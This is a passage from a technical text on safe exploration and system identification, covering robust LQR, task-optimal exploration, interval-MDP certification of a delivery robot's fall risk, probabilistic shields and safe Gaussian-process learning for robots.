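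For larger systems, Dean and colleagues replace this inequality with a matrix condition. Searching over $K$ directly is hard, so they search over the ways the closed loop could respond to a disturbance, which gives a problem that standard solvers can handle. The solution includes a number $\gamma$ below 1 that limits the share of the stability margin that model errors could use up. The square root of the real average cost is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its value in the model. With enough trials, the gap to the lowest possible cost shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The method is more cautious than necessary because it also allows for errors that change from step to step.

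Their test system has three states in a row, each with its own input. At every step, each state grows by 1% and also gains 1% of the value of each of its neighbours. Without control, the fastest-growing pattern of states grows by 2.4% per step. The objective weights control effort a thousand times as heavily as deviation ($R=I$ and $Q=0.001\,I$), so the best controller applies only small inputs and a small modelling error matters. If the pattern's growth factor is estimated as 0.98 instead of 1.024, the computed gain is 0.017, and the real pattern still grows by 0.7% per step.

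Dean and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times for each number of trials, with six steps per trial. Even after 60 trials, the plain controller stabilised the real system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions, and nothing in the plain calculation indicated the other 20 or so failures. More trials make these undetected failures rarer. The robust method found stabilising controllers from few trials, and any controller it returns stabilises the real system as long as the error bounds are correct. When the data are too poor, its solver reports that no controller meets the condition. For the robust method, the main effect of more trials is that this happens less often.

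Because the robust method is cautious, its controller often had a higher cost than the plain controller when the plain one worked. Much of this gap came from minimising the cost bound. When Dean and colleagues instead minimised the cost in the model and required only that the controller stabilise every plausible system, the robust controllers performed nearly ten times better.

### Exploring for a particular task

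Random inputs are chosen without regard to the controller's task. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, look for the inputs that lead to the controller that performs best on its task. They consider a stable system, a single run of $T$ steps and a limit on average input power. They don't count performance during the run itself.

Let $\theta$ contain all entries of $A$ and $B$, and let $e$ be the error in its estimate. Cost is flat around its minimum, so a controller computed from the estimate costs about $\tfrac12e^\top He$ more than the best one. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly each combination of errors affects the cost. Let $\Gamma$ be the average information per step, in units where the estimate's covariance is about $\sigma_w^2\Gamma^{-1}/T$. The expected excess cost is then roughly

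$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2T}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\Gamma^{-1}\big).$$

This is the A-criterion from flight testing, weighted for the task. If ten parameters are equally easy to measure but only one affects the controller, dividing the information evenly among them makes the excess cost ten times its minimum.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For long enough runs, no exploration policy within the power limit can do better by more than a constant factor on every system in a small neighbourhood of the true one. The bound must cover a neighbourhood because a procedure that always returns the right controller for one system needs no data if that system is the true one.

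The best inputs again depend on the unknown system, so their algorithm, TOPLE, works in phases:

1. Run the system with white noise and fit a model by least squares.
2. Compute $H$ for the fitted model and find the periodic inputs that minimise $\mathrm{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$ in it.
3. Run the system for longer, giving half the power to these inputs and half to white noise.
4. Refit the model to all the data and return to step 2, doubling the length of each new phase.
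5. When the run ends, compute the controller as if the final estimates were exact.

Step 2 is a convex problem in the frequency domain, like designing the cheapest industrial test. TOPLE matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor and constants. The constants are 480 in the guarantee and 1/64 in the lower bound, so "optimal" here refers only to scaling, and TOPLE's actual performance could still be far from the best possible.

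In one of their examples, one slow state keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value at each step, and the other states keep nothing. Inputs accumulate in the slow state, so it is easy to excite, and task-blind designs put most of their power into the others. But disturbances also accumulate in the slow state, so most of the cost arises there. As $\rho$ approaches 1, TOPLE's excess cost grows like $1/(1-\rho)^2$, while that of a task-blind design that minimises the largest parameter error grows like $1/(1-\rho)^3$. When $\rho$ is close enough to 1, reducing $1-\rho$ by a factor of ten therefore makes the ratio of the task-blind design's excess cost to TOPLE's ten times larger. Simulations with 60,000 steps showed the same pattern, even though the task-blind designs had access to the true system.

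TOPLE's final step is certainty equivalence, which often failed in the three-state experiment. Those failures are consistent with TOPLE's optimality proof, which applies only once the run is long enough for small model errors to barely raise the cost. In a shorter run, the certainty-equivalent controller may be unstable. The required length depends on the unknown system, so an engineer can't tell from the theorem alone whether a run is long enough.

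As in adaptive control, good performance during learning produces uninformative data, and Wagenmaker and colleagues quantify the effect. The algorithms that best limit total excess cost during learning accumulate about $\sqrt T$ of it over $T$ steps. The controller computed from such a run has an excess cost of at least order $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/T$ for a run devoted to exploration.

### Certifying a safety limit

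A stable system can still leave its safe range. In the one-state example, suppose harm means that $|x|$ exceeds 5 within 100 steps, starting from zero, and the disturbances have standard deviation 1. Gains of $k=0.6$ and $k=1$ both pass the stability test. With $k=1$, the real factor is at most 0.6, so the state's standard deviation stays below 1.25 and the probability of harm is at most 0.63%. With $k=0.6$, the factor could be as high as 0.92 and the standard deviation as high as 2.55. The state could then be out of range about 5% of the time, which gives no useful bound over 100 steps. If the error bounds hold with 95% confidence, the engineer can claim with the same confidence that the probability of harm is below 1% for $k=1$, but not for $k=0.6$.

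Estimation errors also affect a safety limit differently from a cost. Near the optimal controller, an error of size $e$ raises the cost by order $e^2$ but shifts the predicted distance to a safety limit by order $e$. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the excess cost to a quarter but only halves the safety margin the engineer must leave. With no margin, a controller that exactly meets the limit in the fitted model will violate it on the real system about half the time, however long the experiment runs.

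The test should also concentrate on different parameters, because a parameter that hardly affects the best controller can still strongly affect a limited quantity such as the peak pressure. If $g$ is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the parameters, the variance of the predicted quantity is about $\sigma_w^2\,g^\top\Gamma^{-1}g/T$. The engineer should therefore minimise $g^\top\Gamma^{-1}g$ instead of $\mathrm{tr}(H\Gamma^{-1})$. With several limits, the design has to reduce the largest of these variances, much like the G-criterion.

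The theory behind TOPLE requires a smooth objective, and a maximum over several limits isn't smooth. Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest a smooth approximation, but a closer approximation has larger derivatives, which increases the data their theorem requires. Their power limit also applies to the average input, so it doesn't keep the state within a safe range during exploration. Coarse-ID control extends more directly to safety limits because its robustness argument works for other ways of measuring a response, one of which Dean and colleagues later used for systems with limits on states and inputs.

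### How much designed inputs can gain

Whether input design is worth the effort depends on how much the engineer already knows. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) assume that the true system is on a known, finite list of candidates and that the noise covariance, or an upper bound on it, is known. The expected evidence against a wrong candidate is then proportional to $U^\top WU$ plus a contribution from the disturbances, where $U$ is the whole input sequence and the matrix $W$ depends on how the candidate differs from the true system. The best input against that candidate puts all its energy into the direction with the largest eigenvalue of $W$. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all directions, so its expected contribution scales with the average eigenvalue instead.

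Suppose one input drives the only part of the system where the candidates differ, and $d$ other inputs drive parts that are already known. Only $1/(d+1)$ of white noise's energy then helps distinguish the candidates. But if all eigenvalues of $W$ are equal, white noise is optimal. Designed inputs also have less advantage over white noise when many candidates differ from the truth in different ways, because no single direction separates them all.

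Chatzikiriakos and colleagues simulated both situations on a system with three states and two inputs. When four candidates differed in only two respects, designed inputs identified the true system much faster than white noise. When they drew 20 alternatives at random around the true system, the designed inputs were still better, but by much less. The optimisation problem that produces these inputs is generally not convex and can be difficult to solve when there are many candidates.

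*Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (Ito and Proutiere, 2026) does not need a list of candidates. It assumes that $B$ is known and $A$ is stable, and its algorithm resets the state once. Each input must have mean zero given everything observed so far, so the inputs can be noise with an adjustable covariance but not sine waves. Under these conditions, the number of steps needed to estimate $A$ is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the state's long-run covariance. The algorithm first estimates $A$ using evenly spread noise, then chooses the noise covariance that maximises this eigenvalue in the fitted model. For high accuracy and confidence, the number of steps it needs matches the paper's lower bound up to a factor that doesn't depend on $A$.

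Their formula also limits how much design can help. With $p$ inputs, no covariance within the power limit exceeds $p$ times the evenly spread one, so design can raise the smallest eigenvalue by at most a factor of $p$, and not at all with a single input. This bound doesn't apply to the TOPLE example, where the gains were unlimited, because the inputs there could be periodic and the task gave some errors far more weight than others.

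An engineer with no good reason to single out a few directions therefore loses little by using white noise. White noise also excites directions that the engineer might wrongly consider irrelevant.

### What the guarantee inherits

All these results assume a linear system, and more data can't correct the error that results if the system is nonlinear. Suppose the real effect of an input is $u-0.1u^3$. For small inputs the correct coefficient is 1, but with $\sigma_u=1$ the least-squares estimate converges to 0.7, and the bound keeps shrinking around this wrong value as $N$ grows. With $\sigma_u=0.1$ the estimate converges to 0.997, but the engineer needs 100 times as many trials to get the same random error. The formula for $\|\hat B-B\|$ reflects only the benefit of larger inputs, so the engineer has to use other knowledge to decide how large they can be.

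Similarly, if the disturbances are twice as large as assumed, the proven bounds should be twice as wide. Correlation between disturbances is worse because it biases the fit. In a one-state system with $b=1$, two-step trials and $\sigma_u=\sigma_w$, a correlation of 0.3 between successive disturbances shifts the estimate of $a$ by 0.15, however many trials the engineer runs.

Known order means that the measured state contains everything from the past that affects the next step. Suppose an actuator delivers half of each command one step late:

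$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+0.5\,u_t+0.5\,u_{t-1}+w_t.$$

An engineer who fits $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$ to many six-step trials with $\sigma_u=\sigma_w=1$ gets $a\approx1.21$ and $b\approx0.5$. With enough data, the error bounds are tiny and the robust method certifies every gain from about 0.42 to 4.4, but the real system is unstable at any gain above 2.

The late half of the command raises the variance of the prediction errors from 1 to about 1.25. An engineer who has measured the disturbances independently can notice the difference. But if the engineer estimates the noise level from the same prediction errors, the missing state looks like slightly stronger noise.

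## Finite decision problems: certifying safety when some actions were rarely tried

Finite decision problems lack the linearity of the previous examples, so an engineer has to estimate each row of the transition probability table from visits to that row's state and action. But the guarantees do not require linearity or normally distributed noise, and one can work them out by hand for a small example.

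### A floor with an open shaft

A delivery robot crosses a floor of nine squares from A to H. The middle square is an open shaft.

| A (start) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | shaft | E |
| F (charger) | G | H (goal) |

The robot moves one square up, down, left or right. On the four squares that border the shaft (B, D, E and G), it sometimes slips and falls in. The operators stretched a net across the shaft and gathered data. The robot crossed 3,000 times by the northern route, A–B–C–E–H, and drove 3,000 times from A through D to the charger at F. It continued from F through G to H only five times.

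The operators now want to remove the net and need to show that a crossing has less than a 1% chance of a fall. They are considering two policies, the northern route and the southern route A–D–F–G–H.

### How counted visits become a bound

Suppose the robot makes the same move $n$ times, each try has the same unknown chance $p$ of harm, and $k$ tries end in harm. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer harms would have had probability $\alpha$:

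$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

The true chance of harm lies at or below this bound with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for every $n$ and every true $p$. If no visit ended in harm, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=\alpha$, so the bound is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, the bound is close to $3/n$. After 300 harmless visits it is 1.0%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million harmless visits. One harm in 300 visits raises the bound to 1.6%.

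Many older algorithms use Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin depends on the number of tries but not on how many ended in harm. After 300 harmless tries it gives an upper bound of 7% on the probability of harm, and a bound of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that better intervals, together with knowledge of the model's structure, cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100. Other intervals are narrower still but can miss the true probability too often in small samples. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects one of these, the Wilson interval, because it is least reliable when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, as it is for rare harms.

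The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the chance of harm stays the same, so it doesn't cover a floor that later gets wet. As with the industrial tests, operators who keep testing until the bound drops below their limit need a wider bound.

### The worst case for two routes

The floor has four unknown slip chances. To be 95% confident that all four bounds hold, the operators can allow each bound a 1.25% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 5%, no matter how the errors are related.

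| Move | Tries | Falls | Upper bound on the chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 3,000 | 0 | 0.15% |
| E to H | 3,000 | 2 | 0.27% |
| D to F | 3,000 | 0 | 0.15% |
| G to H | 5 | 0 | 58% |

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and a probability for each transition. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a range. A robust Markov decision process is more general and allows any set of transition tables. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the set.

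Let $h(s)$ be the worst-case chance of a fall from square $s$ under policy $\pi$. It is 1 in the shaft and 0 at the goal. Elsewhere,

$$h(s)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,\pi(s))}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,h(s'),$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains every next-square distribution that fits the intervals. Working backwards along the northern route, the worst case is 0.27% from E and 0.42% from B. The start has the same value as B, because the robot cannot fall on the way there. The northern route therefore passes the 1% limit. The worst case for the southern route is 58%, nearly all of it from the one move at G.

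The southern route may still be safer. If the true slip chance at G is 0.05%, the robot will complete five tries without a fall 99.8% of the time. But if it is 30%, the robot will still manage this 17% of the time, so five tries do little to distinguish the two cases. The operators would need 511 tries at G without a fall to certify the route.

A planner that treated the observed frequencies as exact would choose the southern route, because its estimated risk is zero, compared with 2 in 3,000 for the northern route.

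The interval model covers every policy at once, including one that a planner finds after searching the model. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, no policy's true risk can exceed its worst-case risk under the model. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses the same argument to bound a policy's performance from below. Covering every policy makes the bound somewhat looser. If the operators had committed to the northern route in advance, they could have treated the 3,000 crossings as one experiment with two falls, which would have given a bound of 0.21% instead of 0.42%.

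When a move has more than two outcomes, the worst-case probabilities must still add up to 1. Suppose a move leads to the shaft with probability 0–2%, to a square with a 10% worst-case risk with probability 10–30%, and to a safe square with probability 60–95%. Each outcome first gets the lower end of its range, for a total of 70%. The remaining 30% goes to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper limits. The shaft ends up with 2%, the risky square with 30% and the safe square with 68%, for a total risk of 5%.

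The model also lets the adversary set each slip chance separately, a property called rectangularity, which keeps the calculation easy but ignores any similarity between the squares. If the operators knew that all four squares had the same slip chance, they could pool the data. Two falls in 9,005 tries would then give an upper bound of 0.07% on that chance, and the southern route would pass easily with a worst case of 0.14%. The five visits to G contribute almost nothing to this certificate, which assumes that G is like the other squares and would be wrong if oil dripped only there.

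### Transitions that never appeared

The zero-event bound shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero, so counting alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. The calculation above used outside knowledge of the graph, which is the set of transitions that can happen. It assumed that the robot cannot fall into the shaft from a corner square or jump from A to G.

Without the graph, every combination of square, action and next square is possible, so nine squares and four actions give 324 unknown probabilities. If the operators divide the 5% among these probabilities and allow for errors at both ends of each interval, the bound for a move with 3,000 tries and no surprises rises to 0.32%. All four moves on the northern route could also end in the shaft. The route's worst-case risk becomes 1.4%, and it fails the limit on the same data.

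*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround, assuming that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If the lower bounds for the outcomes already seen add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, no other outcome is possible. In the example, 3,000 tries from A that all led to B give a lower bound of 99.68%, which rules out any other outcome if $p_{\min}$ is 1%. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.1%, it would take about 9,500 such tries.

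This is a strong assumption in a safety case. A $p_{\min}$ of 1% means that no hazard can be rarer than 1%, and rare hazards are often the ones a certificate is supposed to cover. Assuming the graph is known can be easier to defend, since an engineer can sometimes derive it from a building's layout or a machine's mechanics.

### Exploring before the specification exists

The operators gathered their data to answer one question, so if a later rule closes the northern corridor at night, the log will not support a claim about the only remaining route. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) examines how to gather data that can be used to answer any such question. Its algorithm explores without a reward. Afterwards, someone supplies a reward function, possibly chosen to make the problem as hard as possible, and the algorithm must find a nearly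 optimal policy from the existing data.

They prove that, with enough data, the model's value for every policy under every reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. A harm specification is one such reward. If the reward is 1 when the robot first enters a harmful state and 0 otherwise, a policy's value is its probability of harm. The same log can therefore support claims about hazards that nobody had thought of when the robot was exploring, as long as the recorded states show whether the harm occurred.

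The algorithm has to reach states that may be hard to reach. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps per episode. For each state and step, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Set the reward to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 everywhere else.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on this reward, which yields policies that reach the state about as often as possible.
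3. Change these policies so that they choose a random action once they arrive.

It then pools all the policies and gathers the final data set by repeatedly drawing one at random.

Let $\lambda$ be the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given state at a given step. The policies trained for that state reach it with probability at least about $\lambda/2$. In each episode, the algorithm draws one of these policies with probability $1/(SH)$, and on reaching the state they take each action with probability $1/A$. The data therefore contain each action there with probability at least $\lambda/(2SAH)$. Since no policy reaches the state with probability above $\lambda$, the coverage coefficient is at most $2SAH$ for every policy. For the nine-square floor with four steps, this bound is 288.

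The guarantee leaves out states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. Nobody could gather much data there, and errors in those states hardly change any policy's value.

The number of episodes grows as $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, times a power of $H$ and logarithmic factors. For a single reward known in advance, it grows as $SA/\varepsilon^2$. Jin and colleagues prove that the extra factor of $S$ is unavoidable if the data must serve every possible reward. With one known reward, the learner only needs to estimate the average value of what follows each action, but to be ready for all rewards it must learn the probability of each of up to $S$ next states. They leave open whether a short list of rewards, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would require fewer episodes. Steier describes collecting the extra data up front as worthwhile when many tasks share one data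 set.

The theorem's bound is far too large to be practical in the example. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, its two terms come to about 3 billion and 43 billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. The theorem is useful for how the required number of episodes scales, and an engineer can still compute much tighter intervals from the counts after the exploration. However, the scaling is poor for rare harms. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1% to one in a million multiplies the leading term by 100 million, whereas the zero-event bound would need only 10,000 times as many visits.

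Exploration for one known specification can stop much earlier. Once the northern route is clearly good enough, further visits to G do not help with that specification. Stopping early requires less data if the specification is final, but a team that expects its list of hazards to grow has a reason to collect the broader data.

Reward-free exploration can also be dangerous. The shaft is one of the states it is designed to reach, so it trains policies to fall in as often as possible. It is suitable only in a simulator or with a net to catch the robot. Robots that must stay safe while they explore need other methods.

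### Shields for unknown environments

A shield is a component that blocks an action if the model predicts too high a risk of harm. Most shields assume that the model is exact. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), for example, proves that its shields keep the overall risk below a limit, but it requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities. Several other papers from 2026 compute shields from data and obtain their coverage in different ways.

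Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator that can start from any state to sample every state and action equally often, between 10 and 20,000 times each. They build Clopper–Pearson intervals and give the agent a violation budget, the risk it may still take. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 1% and makes a move with a worst-case risk of 0.15%. If it survives, it has about 0.86% left. An agent that stays within its budget keeps the worst-case risk of the whole run below the limit.

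Their theorem guarantees this in the true environment whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do at the chosen confidence level. It assumes a finite set of safety-relevant states and either a known graph or a known $p_{\min}$. The guarantee applies only to the environment that produced the samples, so if they came from a simulator that differs from the real machine, it does not cover the real machine.

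In the experiments, shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met it, though in one task they could not be built until there were enough data. Each safety figure comes from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if none of the 45 had a violation, that would only bound the risk at 6.4%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests.

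In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) start from a fixed log, so the earlier policy determines their coverage. They assume that the graph and the unsafe states are known and that every state has at least one action that passes the risk threshold. On an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes, policies learned with the shield from small data sets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Policies learned without the shield also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

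Their theorem guarantees that after each permitted action, the agent could still continue safely enough, but it doesn't limit the risk that builds up over a whole run. If every step carries a 1% risk and the threshold is 1%, an agent could take 100 such steps and have a 63% chance of coming to harm. When no action passes the threshold, the implementation permits the actions closest to it, and the theorem no longer applies.

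In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect data while the shield is running and update the shield every 1,000 episodes. This creates a problem similar to the one in adaptive control, where good control produces uninformative data. A cautious shield treats an untried action the same as one known to be dangerous. It blocks the move from G because the risk could be as high as 58%, so the robot never gathers the data that would show the move is safe.

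One remedy is to judge actions by the lower end of the interval, which lets the robot try anything not yet shown to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues mostly keep the cautious shield but let the agent ignore it on 5% of steps and choose an action at random. Those steps have no protection, so the method reduces harm during learning but does not bound it. The method again requires a known graph. Their default intervals also lack a finite-sample guarantee, because intervals with that guarantee sometimes needed more data than the agent had collected.

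The final policies were still much safer in some tasks. In one, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The unshielded policy failed in 99.2% of episodes and the shielded one in about 4%. In another, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose dangers come late. Shields with a lookahead of up to 75 steps allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in harm. A lookahead of 100 steps reduced this to zero.

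### Games with more than one decision-maker

Coverage is harder to obtain when the outcome depends on several agents acting at the same time, because the data must then include combinations of actions that no single agent can produce alone. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies two players who want a stable pair of strategies, meaning that neither could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own strategy.

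Their algorithm plans its exploration in a modified model that gives a reward for reaching any combination with too few visits. It maximises the worst-case chance of reaching such a combination over all transition tables that fit the data. The real chance is at least as high, which lets them prove how many runs are enough. That number grows as $S^2A/(p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $A$ is the number of joint actions and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the chance of reaching the least accessible combination.

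This planning helped much more in some games than in others. In one where the reward comes only after a sequence of coordinated moves, it needed 43 million runs, while random actions needed 730 million. In a small traffic-merging game, it needed 6.9 million and random actions needed 7.0 million. Maximising the best-case chance instead worked almost equally well in all four games where the two were compared, so the worst-case version matters mainly for the proof.

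The theorem assumes a known graph, known rewards and a positive chance of reaching every relevant combination. It also assumes that one central learner controls both players during exploration. This is possible for two robots with the same owner, but not on a public road, where an engineer cannot make other drivers brake or swerve until every combination has been tried enough times.

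## Robots that must stay safe while they gather data

A physical robot usually has nothing to protect it if an action goes wrong. Its speed and position vary continuously, so it almost never repeats exactly the same state and action, and counting visits no longer works. The robot has to predict the effects of untried actions from the ones it has tried, and the tests it would learn most from are often the most dangerous.

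Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a ledge and starts to brake 10 metres before it. The robot needs $0.5u^2$ metres to stop from a speed of $u$ m/s, so speeds up to 4.47 m/s are safe, but the operators don't know this formula. Testing at 1 m/s is safe but teaches them little about higher speeds. They would learn much more from a test at 5 m/s, but the robot would go over the ledge.

### From tested speeds to untested ones

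In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) state that safe learning is impossible in general without further assumptions, because in a discontinuous system a slight change of controller can have drastically different results. They assume that the system is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its response changes by at most a constant $L$ per unit change in state or action.

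Suppose the operators know that the stopping distance grows by at most 5 metres for each extra metre per second. A test at 1 m/s gives a stopping distance of 0.5 metres, which leaves 9.5 metres to spare, so every speed up to $1+9.5/5=2.9$ m/s is safe. A test at 2.9 m/s extends the safe range to 4.06 m/s, and the next test extends it to 4.41 m/s. Further tests bring this limit closer to 4.47 m/s but never past it. Flight-test teams widen an aircraft's envelope in much the same way.

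Most recent methods use a Gaussian process instead, which combines all the measurements and allows for noise. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(z,z')$, which describes how closely the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. After $n$ measurements $y$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction at a point $z$ and its uncertainty are

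$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

Here $K_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and $k_n(z)$ those between $z$ and each measured point. After one measurement with $\sigma=0.1$, the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.48 half a length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away, compared with 1 before the measurement. For a given kernel, $\sigma_n$ doesn't depend on the measured values, so the robot can calculate in advance how much a test would reduce the uncertainty, as it can with the Fisher information.

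To turn this into a guarantee, the engineer also needs an upper bound $B$ on the function's norm. This norm measures how large and how sharply varying the function is by the kernel's standards. A single bump $c\,k(z_0,z)$ has norm $|c|$, and a function that wiggles much faster than the length scale has a large norm. If the true function $f$ has norm at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

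$$|f(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\Big(B+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K_n)+2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\,\sigma_n(z)$$

for every point $z$ and every $n$ at once. This is a confidence band around the prediction. Unlike the guarantee of Liu and Khosravi for industrial plants, it doesn't average over a prior, because it holds for each function whose norm is within the bound.

### Expanding a safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses such bands to search for good settings without trying unsafe ones. Many later methods follow the same basic procedure:

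1. Start from at least one action known to be safe.
2. Compute the pessimistic set, which contains the actions that are safe even if the truth lies at the worst edge of the band.
3. Compute the optimistic set, which contains the actions that would be safe if the truth lay at the best edge.
4. Try the action in the pessimistic set where the band is widest, update the band and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the band is narrow throughout the pessimistic set.

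The pessimistic set determines what the robot may do. The data have already ruled out everything outside the optimistic set, so that set shows what the robot could still gain.

A moving robot can take an action that is harmless now but leads to a state from which no controller can recover. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require the robot to stay in a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current controller always returns it to its target. They certify the region with a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If every step from a state with $v(x)\le c$ reduces $v$, a robot that starts in the set of such states never leaves it.

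The next state is uncertain, so they check the upper edge of the band for $v$ after the step. They do this on a grid of states and require $v$ to decrease by some margin, to cover the states between grid points. Their algorithm alternates between measuring the most uncertain state-action pair inside the region and choosing the controller that makes the certified region as large as possible. In one example, it started from a controller that was safe only near the target and reached the largest safe region after 30 measurements. In a separate experiment, it improved a neural-network controller for a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

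A grid with 100 values per dimension has 10,000 points for a pendulum with two state variables, but a trillion for a drone with six. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method depends on someone resetting the system by hand at each time step.

### Maximum safe dynamics learning

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. The robot learns its dynamics during a single continuous run and plans sequences of actions instead of checking every state on a grid.

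Let $\mathcal F_n$ be the set of all dynamics that lie inside every confidence band so far. The robot starts in a known safe set of states, where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. For a drone, these could be hovering states. A plan of $H$ steps is pessimistically safe if, for every model in $\mathcal F_n$ and every disturbance within a known bound, the robot respects all its limits and ends in the safe set. A plan is optimistically safe if the same holds for at least one model in $\mathcal F_n$, with a margin $\epsilon$. If the true dynamics lie in $\mathcal F_n$, every pessimistically safe plan is truly safe.

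A robot can't reliably steer to an unfamiliar state without knowing the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues look for a pessimistically safe plan that, under at least one model in $\mathcal F_n$, passes through a point where the band is at least $\epsilon_d$ wide. The robot then carries out the plan. If it stays near the predicted path, it measures the uncertain point. If it strays from the path, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the robot has recorded data there.

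To make this precise, suppose the band were narrower than $\epsilon_c$ everywhere on the real path. The real and predicted paths could then drift apart only slowly. The width of the band changes by at most $L_w$ per unit of distance, so it would have to be at least $\epsilon_c$ at the point the robot actually reached, which is a contradiction. The argument works if

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k,$$

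where $\bar\eta$ bounds the disturbances and $L$ limits how fast nearby paths can separate. Every run therefore records at least one point where the band was at least $\epsilon_c$ wide. For smooth kernels, a robot can make only a limited number of such measurements before the bands become narrow.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot respects its limits at all times and stops exploring after a finite number of plans, which a formula gives. By then the robot has certified every plan that is truly safe with margin $\epsilon$ and that it could have reached through other safe plans, apart from a short detour to the plan's starting point. They call this maximum safe dynamics learning.

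The margin $\epsilon$ can be large. With plans of 31 steps, as in the paper's experiments, the sum in the formula is 182 if $L+L_w=1.1$ and about 575,000 if $L+L_w=1.5$. With sums this large, even small disturbances require a wide margin, so the theorem is most useful for systems in which nearby paths don't separate quickly. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs, and describes its method as close to optimal for the kernel above. The gap from optimal is a power of a logarithm, which for a system with six states and a tolerance of 0.01 is a factor of almost a million, ignoring constant factors.

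A robot with only one task would waste time learning everything that is safe to learn. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward any optimistic plan could earn with the reward the best pessimistic plan is sure to earn. It stops exploring when the two are close, so it learns the dynamics only where they matter for the task.

### What the car and drone experiments test

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a car following a track and a drone tracing a heart shape. They compared it with a controller that never gathers new data and one that explores for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before performing the task. Measured relative to a controller that knows the true dynamics, SageDynX's accumulated tracking error was about a tenth of either alternative's. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, less than the car's 60-millisecond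 time step.

Prajapat and colleagues observed no violations of the limits in ten runs per task. By the zero-event formula for finite problems, that only shows with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 26% per run, so a safety claim would have to depend mostly on the theorem. The planner can't check infinitely many models, so in the experiments it checked 15 sampled ones. The theorem then requires tighter limits to allow for the models between the samples, but the researchers didn't tighten them and adjusted the number of samples instead.

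The simulated robots also started with a lot of knowledge. The car's model was a weighted sum of 9 given functions and the drone's was a weighted sum of 21, with only the weights unknown. This is a much stronger assumption than smoothness. The drone's initial data formed a grid covering the whole permitted range, with two values for each state and input. A real drone would have had to fly to the corners of that range to collect this data.

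### Safe behaviour that the robot never discovers

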